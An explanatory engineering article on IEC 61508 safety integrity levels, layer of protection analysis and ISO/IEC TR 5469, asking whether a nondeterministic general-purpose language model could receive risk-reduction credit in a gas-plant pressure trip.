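# Safety integrity levels and the measured error rates of language models

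## Safety functions, integrity levels and language models

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with protective systems that have to act, such as the shutdown system on a chemical reactor, the interlock on a factory press or the signals on a railway. Engineers treat passive protection, such as a fire wall or a thick vessel wall, separately. Someone must decide how dependable an active system has to be and then produce evidence that it meets that requirement. For electrical, electronic or programmable systems, the main standard for both tasks is IEC 61508, a seven-part document that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Process plants, machinery and cars have their own standards derived from it.

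Before the 1980s, engineers built shutdown logic out of electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many of them doubted that software belonged in a safety system. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course text *Functional Safety*, lists their reasons. Software was less transparent than wiring, and its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them. A small change could introduce a new fault, and nobody had agreed on good practice for writing software. IEC 61508 permits software in safety systems under certain conditions, many of which concern how people develop it. The current edition is the second, from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, with the text still in development.

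### A pressure trip

In a gas plant, for example, an inlet pipe may feed gas into a steel vessel. The vessel and its piping are the equipment under control, the machine, plant or process whose hazards the engineers have to manage. An ordinary control system continuously adjusts the flow to keep the pressure where the operators want it. The gas under pressure is a hazard, the standard's term for a potential source of harm. If the control system jams with the inlet wide open, the pressure climbs and the vessel may burst, which would be a hazardous event.

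To prevent it, the plant has a second system, separate from everyday control. A transmitter measures the pressure. A safety controller compares the reading with a fixed limit, say 12 bar, and closes a valve on the inlet pipe if the reading exceeds it. Engineers call this a trip. The transmitter, controller and valve together carry out one safety function, which is a function that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. These definitions come from IEC 61508. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, reproduces them.

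Each safety function covers "one specific hazardous event". The same controller may also trip the plant on high temperature or high liquid level, but each of those is a separate safety function with its own target. As Lundteigen stresses, a safety integrity level therefore belongs to a function, not to the protective system. A supplier can sell a controller that is suitable for functions of a certain level, but the level describes the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. The same would hold for a language model placed in that chain.

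The trip can fail in two ways. The valve may close when the pressure is normal, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. Or the valve may stay open when the pressure passes 12 bar, because its stem has seized, the transmitter has frozen at an old reading, or somebody entered the wrong limit. Only the second is a dangerous failure, one that leaves the safety function unable to act when required. The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply only to dangerous failures, so a trip that shuts the plant down every week for no reason could still meet the strictest of them.

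A dangerous failure can also go unnoticed. A seized valve looks the same as a working one until it has to move, so the plant keeps running without protection. The fault shows up only when the pressure rises and the valve doesn't move, or when a technician operates the valve in a scheduled check called a proof test.

### The four levels and their limits

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependably a safety function must work, on a scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level has two numerical limits, because the sensible way to count failures depends on how often the plant needs the function.

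A pressure trip may wait years for a real demand, so engineers measure the chance that it will be out of order when one comes, called the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). An interlock that stops a press whenever a worker reaches in may have to act hundreds of times a day. A yearly test is little help there, because the next demand will expose a fault long before the test does. For such functions, engineers use the average rate of dangerous failures per hour, called the dangerous failure frequency (PFH).

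The boundary between the two measures lies at one demand a year. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a certification company's guide, gives the three modes of operation from the 2010 edition:

- low demand mode, where the function acts only on demand and demands come no more than once a year;
- high demand mode, where it acts only on demand and demands come more than once a year;
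- continuous mode, where the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

High demand and continuous mode share the hourly limits. Sources differ slightly on the boundary between low and high demand mode. Lundteigen puts a function with exactly one demand a year in high demand mode. The entry *mode of operation (SIL)* in Electropedia, an online IEC reference, adds the condition that, in low demand mode, demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. An assessor with a function close to the boundary should check which wording the project has adopted.

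| Level | PFD, low demand | Failures allowed | PFH, high demand or continuous | The same limit in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 0.1 | fewer than 1 in 10 demands | below 1 in 10^5 hours | 1 in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | below 0.01 | fewer than 1 in 100 demands | below 1 in 10^6 hours | 1 in about 110 years |
| SIL 3 | below 0.001 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | below 1 in 10^7 hours | 1 in about 1,100 years |
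| SIL 4 | below 0.0001 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | below 1 in 10^8 hours | 1 in about 11,000 years |

Each level spans a factor of ten, so SIL 2 in low demand mode covers a probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.001 up to 0.01. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a required PFD of 0.005, which means it may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If the plant makes one demand a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years, whereas without the function it would occur every year.

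The two sets of limits nearly match at the boundary between them, which is one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.1 lets through an average of 0.1 events a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1.1 events in 100,000 hours, close to the SIL 1 limit of 0.00001 per hour. Although 0.00001 is ten thousand times smaller than 0.1, the hourly limit is not ten thousand times harder to meet, because 0.1 is a probability per demand and 0.00001 is a rate per hour.

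The limits also apply to the whole chain, so no single part can use up the full allowance. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, tells its users to add up the PFH values of all the parts of a function and compare the sum with the maximum for the required level.

A function with a PFD of 0.1 or more falls short of SIL 1, the lowest level. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of the third edition, sets a lower limit on the failure rate of any single system of 1 failure in 100,000 demands, or 1 in 10^9 hours, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable, while railway signalling depends on many SIL 4 functions because it has few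 other ways of reducing the risk.

### Random and systematic failures

Valves corrode, springs fatigue and circuits burn out. Nobody can predict the day on which a particular valve will seize, but someone who watches thousands of them can work out a rate. These are random hardware failures, and the arithmetic of PFD suits them well. Suppose a valve seizes at a rate of 2 in a million hours and a technician tests it once a year. Just after a test the chance that it has seized is close to zero. By the end of the year the chance has grown to 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. The average over the year is half of that:

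PFD ≈ (failure rate × test interval) / 2 = (0.000002 × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0088

That is just under the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 and leaves almost nothing for the transmitter and the controller. Testing every six months lowers the valve's share to 0.0044 because a fault stays hidden for half as long, although the valve itself is no more reliable.

Suppose instead that the valve is sound but a programmer has typed 21 bar where the limit should be 12. The trip will fail every time the pressure peaks between 12 and 21 bar. It will fail the same way in every plant that runs the program, and a second controller running it will fail along with the first. The fault does not get worse with time, and a proof test at 25 bar will never reveal it. This is a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause in design, specification or procedure that people must change to remove the failure. Software does not wear out,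 so all its failures are systematic. They may still look random, because the condition that exposes the fault may occur rarely and without warning.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, engineers worked mostly on random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone. As software took over more of those functions, they turned to human mistakes in design and development.

According to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures, which result from mistakes, "cannot in general be quantified". The draft nevertheless allows a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard to claim that the function achieves its numerical target. So when an assessor accepts that a trip has a PFD below 0.01, a calculation supports the hardware's part of that figure, but only a record of careful work supports the software's part. Some reliability researchers disagree with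 this approach and estimate failure probabilities for software, but IEC 61508 does not assign software a failure rate.

Software gets a grade for systematic capability instead. The grade expresses how confident an assessor can be that an element is free enough of systematic failures for a given SIL, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 that matches the four SILs. It depends mainly on how the element was developed. The standard marks techniques for each SIL as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, and a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. In the extracts that Lundteigen reproduces, documenting every step of development is mandatory at all four levels, and the required thoroughness rises from low to high. Programmers should use a strongly typed language, in which the compiler catches many errors before the program runs, and should avoid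 features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers. From SIL 3 upwards, systematic or automated checking of the error-prone parts of the language is also highly recommended.

A good failure figure does not make up for a poor systematic capability grade. In the automation company ABB's method for verifying a SIL, a function must pass separate checks on systematic capability, PFD or dangerous failure rate, and hardware fault tolerance.

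### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. In training, a developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks have rated well. Suppose an engineer enters a pressure of 14 bar and a limit of 12, and asks for one word, "close" or "hold". The model might give "close" a probability of 98% and "hold" 2%. The software would then print the wrong word in about one of every fifty runs on the same input, unless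 the engineer had set it to always choose the most likely token. Engineers call this nondeterminism. Many current models also write out long working before the answer, and an unlikely token chosen early in the working can change everything that follows.

Nobody specifies in advance what such a function should return for each input. A conventional trip starts from a written requirement, for instance that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. Engineers refine the requirement step by step, down to the card and channel on which the signal arrives, and a reviewer can trace the code back to it. For a trained system, as Lundteigen points out, the specification is only implicit in the training data, so reviewers have no such document to check the system against. Developers of language models do publish guidance on how they want their models to behave, but it sets out aims and does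 not fix the right output for a given input. The specification is even less complete for a general-purpose model. An engineer who trains a small network to recognise overpressure has at least chosen the task, gathered data for it and thought about what the inputs will look like. The developer of a general-purpose model has not trained it for any particular task. The same weights can draft letters, translate and write code, and users set the task through a written instruction when they use the model. The developer therefore trains it without knowing about the vessel or involving the people who run it.

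### The question

Researchers and developers often publish the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly. A score of 98% leaves an error rate of 0.02, which falls within the limits for SIL 1, but that is not enough to assign the model this level. The 2% includes harmless wrong answers, and the test questions may not resemble the demands of a gas plant. For software, IEC 61508 also replaces measured failure rates with a grade for careful development, which is hard to award to something without a specification. Still, a model that draws its answers at random has a measurable failure rate, which the wrongly typed pressure limit does not, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence.

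Credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety assessment allows engineers to claim for a component. An assessor must decide whether a nondeterministic, general-purpose language model can receive any credit as part of a safety function and, if so, up to which integrity level. If it can receive none, engineers may use it only outside the safety function, where the valve will close at 12 bar whatever the model outputs.

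## Setting the failure target for a safety function

The required integrity level comes from the hazard, so engineers can work it out before anyone has chosen the equipment. They estimate how often the dangerous situation would arise, allow for the protection already in place, and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. The safety function must provide the remaining reduction in frequency. Process plants commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified form of risk assessment, for this.

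### Layer of protection analysis

The analysis takes one scenario at a time, in which one cause leads to one harmful outcome. In the gas plant scenario, the ordinary control system fails with the inlet open and the vessel bursts.

1. Estimate how often the cause would occur, which engineers call the initiating event frequency. Here the vessel overpressures 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
2. List the other independent protection layers, leaving out the trip. The vessel has a relief valve, a mechanical device that opens under excess pressure and vents the gas. It fails once in 100 demands, so its PFD is 0.01.
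3. Multiply the two to get the frequency of the outcome without the trip: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one burst in 1,000 years.
4. Set the tolerable frequency. This company accepts 5 bursts in a million years, or 0.000005 a year.
5. Divide the tolerable frequency by the frequency without the trip: 0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005.

The trip therefore needs a PFD of 0.005 or lower, which puts it in SIL 2. Engineers also express this target as a risk reduction factor of 200, which is 1 divided by the PFD. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) gives the general formula, in which the frequency of the outcome equals the initiating event frequency multiplied by the PFD of every layer.

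The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the company tolerated only 5 bursts in ten million years, the trip would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The company has less choice about the overpressure rate. ABB also uses 0.1 overpressures a year in an example, where the causes include an external fire and a failure of the control system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, accepts no failure rate better than 1 in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 a year, for a system outside the safety standards. Since 0.1 is already close to that limit, an engineer has little room to reduce the target by claiming a better control system.

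Most vessels can overpressure for more than one reason. If a blocked outlet caused another 0.1 overpressures a year, the total would double and the trip would need a PFD of 0.0025. An engineer who analysed each cause separately against the full tolerable frequency would wrongly get 0.005 both times. Chambers compares the results of both methods for a typical process-industry scenario, with a single cause and with several. Conditional modifiers can raise the required PFD. AIChE describes these as probabilities that apply after the release, such as the chance that somebody is standing nearby. If the company's limit concerned deaths and people were near the vessel a tenth of the time, the required PFD would rise to 0.05, which is only SIL 1. The vessel example uses no modifiers.

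Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, told engineers to check for shared causes of failure, such as material that could plug both a relief valve and the trip's sensors. Such a cause might disable both layers at once, and 0.01 × 0.005 would then greatly understate the chance of losing both.

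### A language model in the trip

Suppose a language model now makes the decision. It reads the plant's alarms and the operators' written notes, and answers "close" or "hold". A fixed limit shuts the plant down whenever the transmitter reads high, while a model might avoid a needless shutdown by learning from the notes that a technician is calibrating the transmitter. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) make the same case for human operators, who can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running.

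The target stays at 0.005, because the hazard has not changed. Where a safety function needs an operator to act, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system and counts the operator's errors towards its PFD. By the same reasoning, the model would be part of the trip and would have to share the 0.005 with the hardware. With yearly tests, the inlet valve in the earlier calculation has a PFD of 0.0088, which is within SIL 2 but exceeds the target by itself. Testing the valve every three months lowers its PFD to about 0.0022 and leaves 0.0028 for everything else. Even with a perfect transmitter, the model could then miss no more than about 1 real overpressure in 360.

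Independence from the control system is a harder problem, because alarms usually reach the screen through that system, which has just failed in this scenario. A pressure reading that freezes at 9 bar can make the controller hold the inlet open and keep the alarm silent, so the model would have nothing to react to. If one control system failure in ten also suppressed or falsified the alarms, the trip's PFD could not fall below 0.1, however good the model was. Even at 0.1, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, 20 times the tolerable frequency.

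Engineers could solve this by giving the model its own pressure transmitter, but a transmitter and a fixed limit already make a complete trip without the model. The alarms and notes would then matter mainly when they led the model to hold the valve open at a reading above 12 bar, and each wrong decision to do so would be a dangerous failure.

### Credit below SIL 1

A protective measure can earn some credit without reaching SIL 1. IEC 61511 lets engineers claim risk reduction for an ordinary control system not built to the safety standards, for example one that automatically cuts the flow at a high reading. The most they can claim is a factor of 10, or a PFD of 0.1, just short of SIL 1. The 2003 edition required a factor "below 10". The second edition (2016; British version BSI, *BS EN 61511-1*, 2018, with a 2017 amendment) allows exactly 10, as Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy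 Kenexis and a member of the committees that develop the standard, explains in a podcast. To claim more, engineers have to design and manage the control system according to the standard.

Kenexis allows the credit only if the equipment can achieve a factor of 10 given how often the plant tests it, and if the plant documents the function, protects it from tampering and controls changes to it. Engineers may count up to two protection layers in the control system, or only one if the control system is also the cause of the scenario. Marszal's calculations support this rule. Two layers that share only the central processor can together reach a factor of 100, but a combined factor of 1,000 is out of reach because a processor failure can disable everything at once. A standby controller does not remove this limit, since it takes over only if something detects the fault in the main one.

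Operators commonly get the same credit for responding to an alarm. Wen lists 0.1 as a typical PFD, and HSE also assumes 0.1 for a well-designed system. HSE accepts that 0.01 may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a claim above a factor of 10 also means that the alarm, the operator and the valve that the operator closes count together as a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 uses this term for a system that has to meet the full standard.

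In the vessel example, this credit lowers the required integrity level by one. Suppose a high-pressure alarm gives an operator enough time to close the inlet pipe by hand, and the response qualifies for a PFD of 0.1. The frequency without the trip falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year, and the trip needs a PFD of only 0.05, which is SIL 1. If the alarm comes through the control system, it is the one layer that engineers may count there, so a model that worked from the same system could not add another factor of 10. Nor could a model that advised the operator, because the model and the operator would form a single layer.

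Bridges and colleagues, who work for a process safety consultancy, set conditions for assigning an operator's response a failure probability of 0.1. They accept the figure on expert judgment alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, explicit instructions, no need to coordinate with other people, and feedback that the action is working. Otherwise the plant needs a calculation or its own test data. An operator whose mistake caused the event cannot also count as the protection against it. The plant must train everyone who might be on shift and keep practising the response.

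Bridges and colleagues' method shows how easily a plant can lose credit for an operator's response. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by factors for lack of practice and poor conditions. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise good conditions, has an error rate of about 0.022. The slight fatigue they consider normal in the industry doubles this. Written procedures of the accuracy they consider normal multiply it by another 20, to about 0.88. On those figures, an ordinary plant would get no credit until it improved its procedures.

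### How often people make mistakes

A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a study of computer storage, draws on values from NASA, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the US nuclear regulator, and finds that most lie between 0.001 and 0.1. The probability of error in responding to an alarm is near the top of this range, because the operator has to work out what is wrong, usually under pressure and after long uneventful periods.

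| Task | Error probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most safety-critical and enterprise work | 0.001 to 0.01 | *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* |
| One step of a procedure, with excellent working conditions | about 0.01 | Bridges and colleagues |
| Diagnosing and answering a critical alarm, with excellent working conditions | 0.1 or slightly better | Bridges and colleagues |
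| Diagnosis in a nuclear control room, with 10 minutes available | 0.1 | 1983 data in Bridges and colleagues |
| The same diagnosis, with 40 minutes available | 0.01 | 1983 data in Bridges and colleagues |

Direct tests on working plants are rarer. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 different alarms. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed, and average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that trained operators know what to do, and the failure rate appears to be well below 1 in 10. But because the card told operators about the alarm, someone who would overlook it among fifty others, or who no longer believes it, would still have passed.

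AI support does not yet justify raising the operator's credit. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected the fault early and listed the steps for recovery. In the two simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. The two groups' error rates did not differ significantly in any scenario, including the hardest, where alarms flooded the screen. With just over 20 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Filtering out the less important alarms, a simpler measure, did reduce errors in the alarm flood.

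These figures suggest that a language model could easily reach the error rate needed for a factor of 10. A model that misjudged 5% of real alarms would do better than the 0.1 failure probability usually assumed for a trained operator. But a low error rate meets only one of the conditions attached to that 0.1. The plant still has to show that the model is independent of the cause, that it answers in time, and that nobody changes it without a fresh check. IEC 61511 does not extend the operator's credit to any device that makes equally few mistakes, so an assessor who gave it to a model would be arguing by analogy. The analogy is weakest for repeated errors, because a second copy of the same model may well misread the same alarm, where a second operator may catch the mistake.

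### Errors per call and failures per hour

Published error rates for language models usually give the share of calls that contain an error, where a call is one run of the model on one input. The SIL limits use failures per demand or failures per hour, and it is easy to compare an error rate with the wrong limit. Human error rates can be confused in a similar way. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research body, notes that an operator's mistake enters LOPA as a yearly rate when it causes the event, but as a probability when the operator is the protection.

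Take a model that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 calls. If the plant calls it once per overpressure and acts on that one answer, the model adds 0.0001 to the PFD of the trip, a fiftieth of the 0.005 available. Now suppose the plant calls the same model every second to keep the pressure safe, so that the function works in continuous mode. An hour contains 3,600 calls:

3,600 × 0.0001 = 0.36 dangerous failures an hour

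A model that receives 3,600 demands an hour and fails with probability 0.0001 on each one fails about once every 2.8 hours. That rate is 36,000 times the SIL 1 limit of 0.00001 failures an hour. Someone who compared 0.0001 with the low-demand limits would have placed the same model in SIL 3.

| Calls to the model | Dangerous failures per hour at 1 error in 10,000 calls | Compared with the SIL 1 limit | Error rate per call needed for SIL 1 |
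|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 0.36 | 36,000 times the limit | below 1 in 360 million |
| Every minute | 0.006 | 600 times the limit | below 1 in 6 million |
| Every hour | 0.0001 | 10 times the limit | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Every day | 0.000004 | within the limit | below 1 in about 4,200 |

The conversion is right only if every such error is a dangerous failure of the function, which is usually not the case for a pressure trip that checks the vessel every second. A wrong "hold" does no harm while the pressure is normal, and during a real overpressure the next call may give the right answer in time. An estimate of 0.36 dangerous failures an hour would then be far too pessimistic. But if something in the notes misleads the model, it may give the same wrong answer every second until the vessel bursts, and calling it more often will not help. Wrong "close" answers are a problem too. If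 they occurred in 1 of 10,000 calls, they would shut the plant down about nine times a day, and the operators would probably disconnect the model within a week.

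## Classifying the model under the safety standards' guidance on AI

An assessor cannot grade a language model's systematic capability from its error rate, however low, because that grade depends mainly on careful development. IEC 61508 held "no usable information" on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization. Specialists in AI and in functional safety therefore wrote a separate document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. Its central table sorts AI components by how directly they affect a safety function and by how far known methods can show that they have the properties safety requires.

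TR stands for technical report. An international standard contains requirements that anyone claiming to follow it must meet, while a technical report contains only information and advice, so nobody can comply with TR 5469 or breach it. The report could still matter after an accident, when an engineer who had ignored it might have to explain why. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts treat both kinds of IEC document as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

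TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The classification table is only an example, so a project may adapt it.

### Usage levels

A usage level rates how directly an AI component can affect a safety function. The definitions below follow TR 5469, and the examples apply them to the gas plant.

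| Level | Position of the AI component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The model's answer closes the inlet valve or holds it open |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | The model warns technicians that the trip's transmitter looks faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Engineers use the model to write the trip's program |
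| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Engineers use the model to program a display that operators read in an emergency |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The model adjusts the gas flow as part of the ordinary control system |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because engineers have separated it and controlled its behaviour | The model drafts shift reports on a computer with no link to the plant's controls |

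The trip in which a model reads alarms and notes and answers "close" or "hold" is at level A1. A fixed limit in the controller doesn't change the level if the model can still hold the valve open above 12 bar.

Engineers might put an operator between the model and the valve, which would move the model to A2 but would not always be safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who can't see black ice, doesn't understand why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An operator whose screen shows a frozen reading of 9 bar could likewise overrule a correct "close". Diagnostic uses at A2 also vary in importance. If technicians trusted the model to spot a faulty transmitter and tested the transmitter less often, each fault the model missed could leave the trip unable to detect an overpressure for months.

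A Level C component is further from the safety function but can still do a lot of harm. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If a model controlled the gas flow badly and the vessel overpressured once a year instead of once in ten years, then even with the relief valve and a trip with a PFD of 0.005, the vessel would burst 1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year. That is ten times the tolerable frequency, even though the trip works as well as before.

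Level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Suppose the fixed-limit trip meets its target of 0.005 by itself, and engineers add a model that can close the valve early but can never hold it open. If the model fails, the plant still meets its target, so level C fits. On this reading, a model can't stay at level C if the engineers claim credit for its risk reduction. Suppose they claim a factor of 10 for the model and build the trip only to a PFD of 0.05. If the model then stopped working, the burst frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year, again ten times too high. The model's failure is now critical, so the model belongs at A1.

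### Technology classes

The other axis has three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the component using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but it is still possible to identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods can show that the component has the required properties.

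TR 5469 distinguishes AI components by where their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, come from. If engineers choose the parameters by hand, they can follow the ordinary safety life cycle, and the component is class I. A component can also be class I if a program learns the parameters from data and people then analyse and verify them. For example, a program might fit a straight line to readings of temperature and pressure in a sealed vessel. An engineer can check the slope against the gas laws, after which it matters little that a program found it. But people often cannot understand and verify the parameters of complex models such as neural networks. A language model has billions of parameters, so it cannot be class I.

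One product can contain elements of different classes. A neural network runs on ordinary software libraries and compiled machine code, which developers can review under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard. Annex A of TR 5469 examines how far IEC 61508-3 applies to such elements and extends its measures against systematic failures. The network itself is more likely to be class II or III. For a language model, the program that picks the next token from the probabilities is ordinary software and could be class I if developed to the standard, but the weights that produce the probabilities could not. The written instruction that sets the model's task is an unusual case because a reviewer can read all of it without knowing how the model will respond.

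### The classification table

TR 5469 gives the same advice for each class at every level from A1 to C, so its table reduces to two rows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing functional safety standards | Apply those concepts together with an appropriate set of additional requirements | No adequate set of properties and methods known at the time of publication |
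| D | Apply the concepts of existing standards | Apply the concepts of existing standards | Apply the concepts of existing standards |

An engineer treats a class I component at levels A1 to C much like any other safety software. The fitted line from the earlier example could even make the trip decision, provided its developers met the requirements for the target SIL.

Class II has a separate cell for each of the five levels. All five call for an "appropriate set of requirements", but the set differs by level. Engineers have to assemble each set from the existing standards and the methods that TR 5469 surveys, which include extra testing, supervision of the AI by other software, redundancy and statistical evaluation. A class II model at A1 would presumably need a more demanding set than the same model at C, but the table gives no figures and does not mention SILs. An assessor therefore can't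 conclude that class II limits the model to SIL 1, or that it allows SIL 3.

For class III, no adequate methods were known for any of the five levels from A1 to C. This includes level C, where the model only runs the ordinary control system. Moving a class III model from making the decision to advising the operator therefore makes no difference under the scheme. Class III models can be used only at level D, where engineers need to show that the model cannot affect the safety function. They can do that with familiar methods, such as separating the computers or isolating the model's software from everything else, and they don't have to show how good its answers are.

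The table also limits the component to learning during development at levels A1 to C, but at level D it may keep learning in use. A language model with fixed weights meets the stricter condition, at least until its supplier replaces it with a new version.

### Deriving acceptance criteria

For components outside class I, TR 5469 describes a three-stage realization principle. The first stage is data acquisition. The second is knowledge induction, which draws knowledge from the data and from human experts and includes training. The third is processing inputs and generating outputs when the finished component is in use. The stages, which are not a project schedule, make engineers examine the data as well as the program, because the data take the place of a written specification.

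At each stage, engineers derive the acceptance criteria in the same way. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation of the draft report, illustrate the steps with verifiability:

1. Choose a desirable property. Theirs is verifiability, and others are robustness and interpretability.
2. Break the property down into topics. For verifiability they ask how to assess the network's performance and how to tell when verification is complete.
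3. Select methods for each topic. Here engineers define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs they will evaluate.
4. Set acceptance criteria from the methods. For an image recognition system, these could be performance figures per pixel, per image, per sequence of images and for the whole dataset.

For the pressure trip, the correct output could be defined as "close" whenever there is a real overpressure, and the inputs as the alarms and notes that occur on this plant. One acceptance criterion could be a miss rate below 1 in 360, which is the share of the trip's target failure probability left for the model after allowing for a valve tested every three months and assuming the transmitter never fails.

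Meeting such criteria has to be part of a wider argument that the risk is acceptable by standards that are not specific to AI. One of these is ALARP, which requires a company to reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers can set the argument out as an assurance case, a structured document that links each safety claim to its evidence.

With a general-purpose model, the plant can carry out the third stage but can do little of the first two. The model's developer chose the training data and ran the training, and the plant's engineers usually see neither. If they treated the model as a finished part and applied the first two stages only to the instruction and examples they add, most of what determines the model's answers would go unexamined.

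Ladkin questions whether TR 5469's picture of AI is general enough. He reads the report as treating an AI component as a store of knowledge that ordinary software queries, for instance to obtain a prediction. He compares this with the NF-15B, an experimental NASA aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. The network was in a feedback loop and sent commands rather than predictions, so Ladkin concludes that the report's reasoning does not apply to it as it stands. TR 5469 notes that its three-stage diagram leaves out feedback loops. Ladkin excludes language models from his discussion. A language model that answers one question about one overpressure fits the report's picture fairly well, but one that adjusts the gas flow fits much less well, because each answer changes the pressure that the model reads next.

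### Class II or class III?

The weights rule out class I, so the class depends on whether additional methods can make up for what the existing standards leave open. TR 5469 places deep learning models in class II or III without deciding which applies to language models, and adds that the effectiveness of the additional methods differs between applications and usage levels. The class therefore applies to a model in a particular use, and the same weights could be class II for one narrow job and class III for another.

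The argument for class II starts with the model's narrow task, which is to give the trip one of two words. Engineers can define the right word for any state of the vessel, collect realistic alarms and notes, and run the model on them as often as they like. Researchers have also developed measures for language models and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists measures such as the rate of unsafe actions, whether a system waits for confirmation before it acts, and whether people can interrupt it. It presents these as quantitative evidence relevant to functional safety analysis, but not as a safety standard. For the trip, the rate of unsafe actions would be the share of real overpressures in which the model answers "hold".

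Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to use such a rate. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that AI can meet the standard's demand for predictable behaviour in a statistical sense, because its failure probability can be known even though nobody can say what it will do in a given case. They would therefore give the AI part of the allowance for random dangerous failures, where ordinary software gets none. In the pressure trip, that part would come out of the 0.0028 left after the valve's share.

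Besides a measured rate, their proposal requires a check of the model itself, which is the main part of the assessment. The developer has to disclose the model to the assessor, the training data have to represent the conditions of use, and someone has to justify the kind of function that the model fits to the data. They demonstrate the check on a simple system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, and they warn that more flexible models are harder to analyse. They also consider relying on experience in service, but SIL 4 would require 300 million hours without a failure, and they conclude that the analysis of the model is unavoidable. That analysis might be feasible for a small network trained on plant data, but it is not feasible at present for a general-purpose language model, because the plant's assessor cannot inspect most of the training data and nobody can check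 billions of weights against a theory of how vessels behave.

This is the main argument for class III. TR 5469 lists several problems with verifying AI, and a general-purpose model has all of them:

- There is no specification written in advance.
- Engineers cannot separate one behaviour from the rest, so a change meant to improve the reading of handwritten notes may also alter the response to alarms.
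- Tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs.
- The behaviour is hard to predict.
- It may drift over time.

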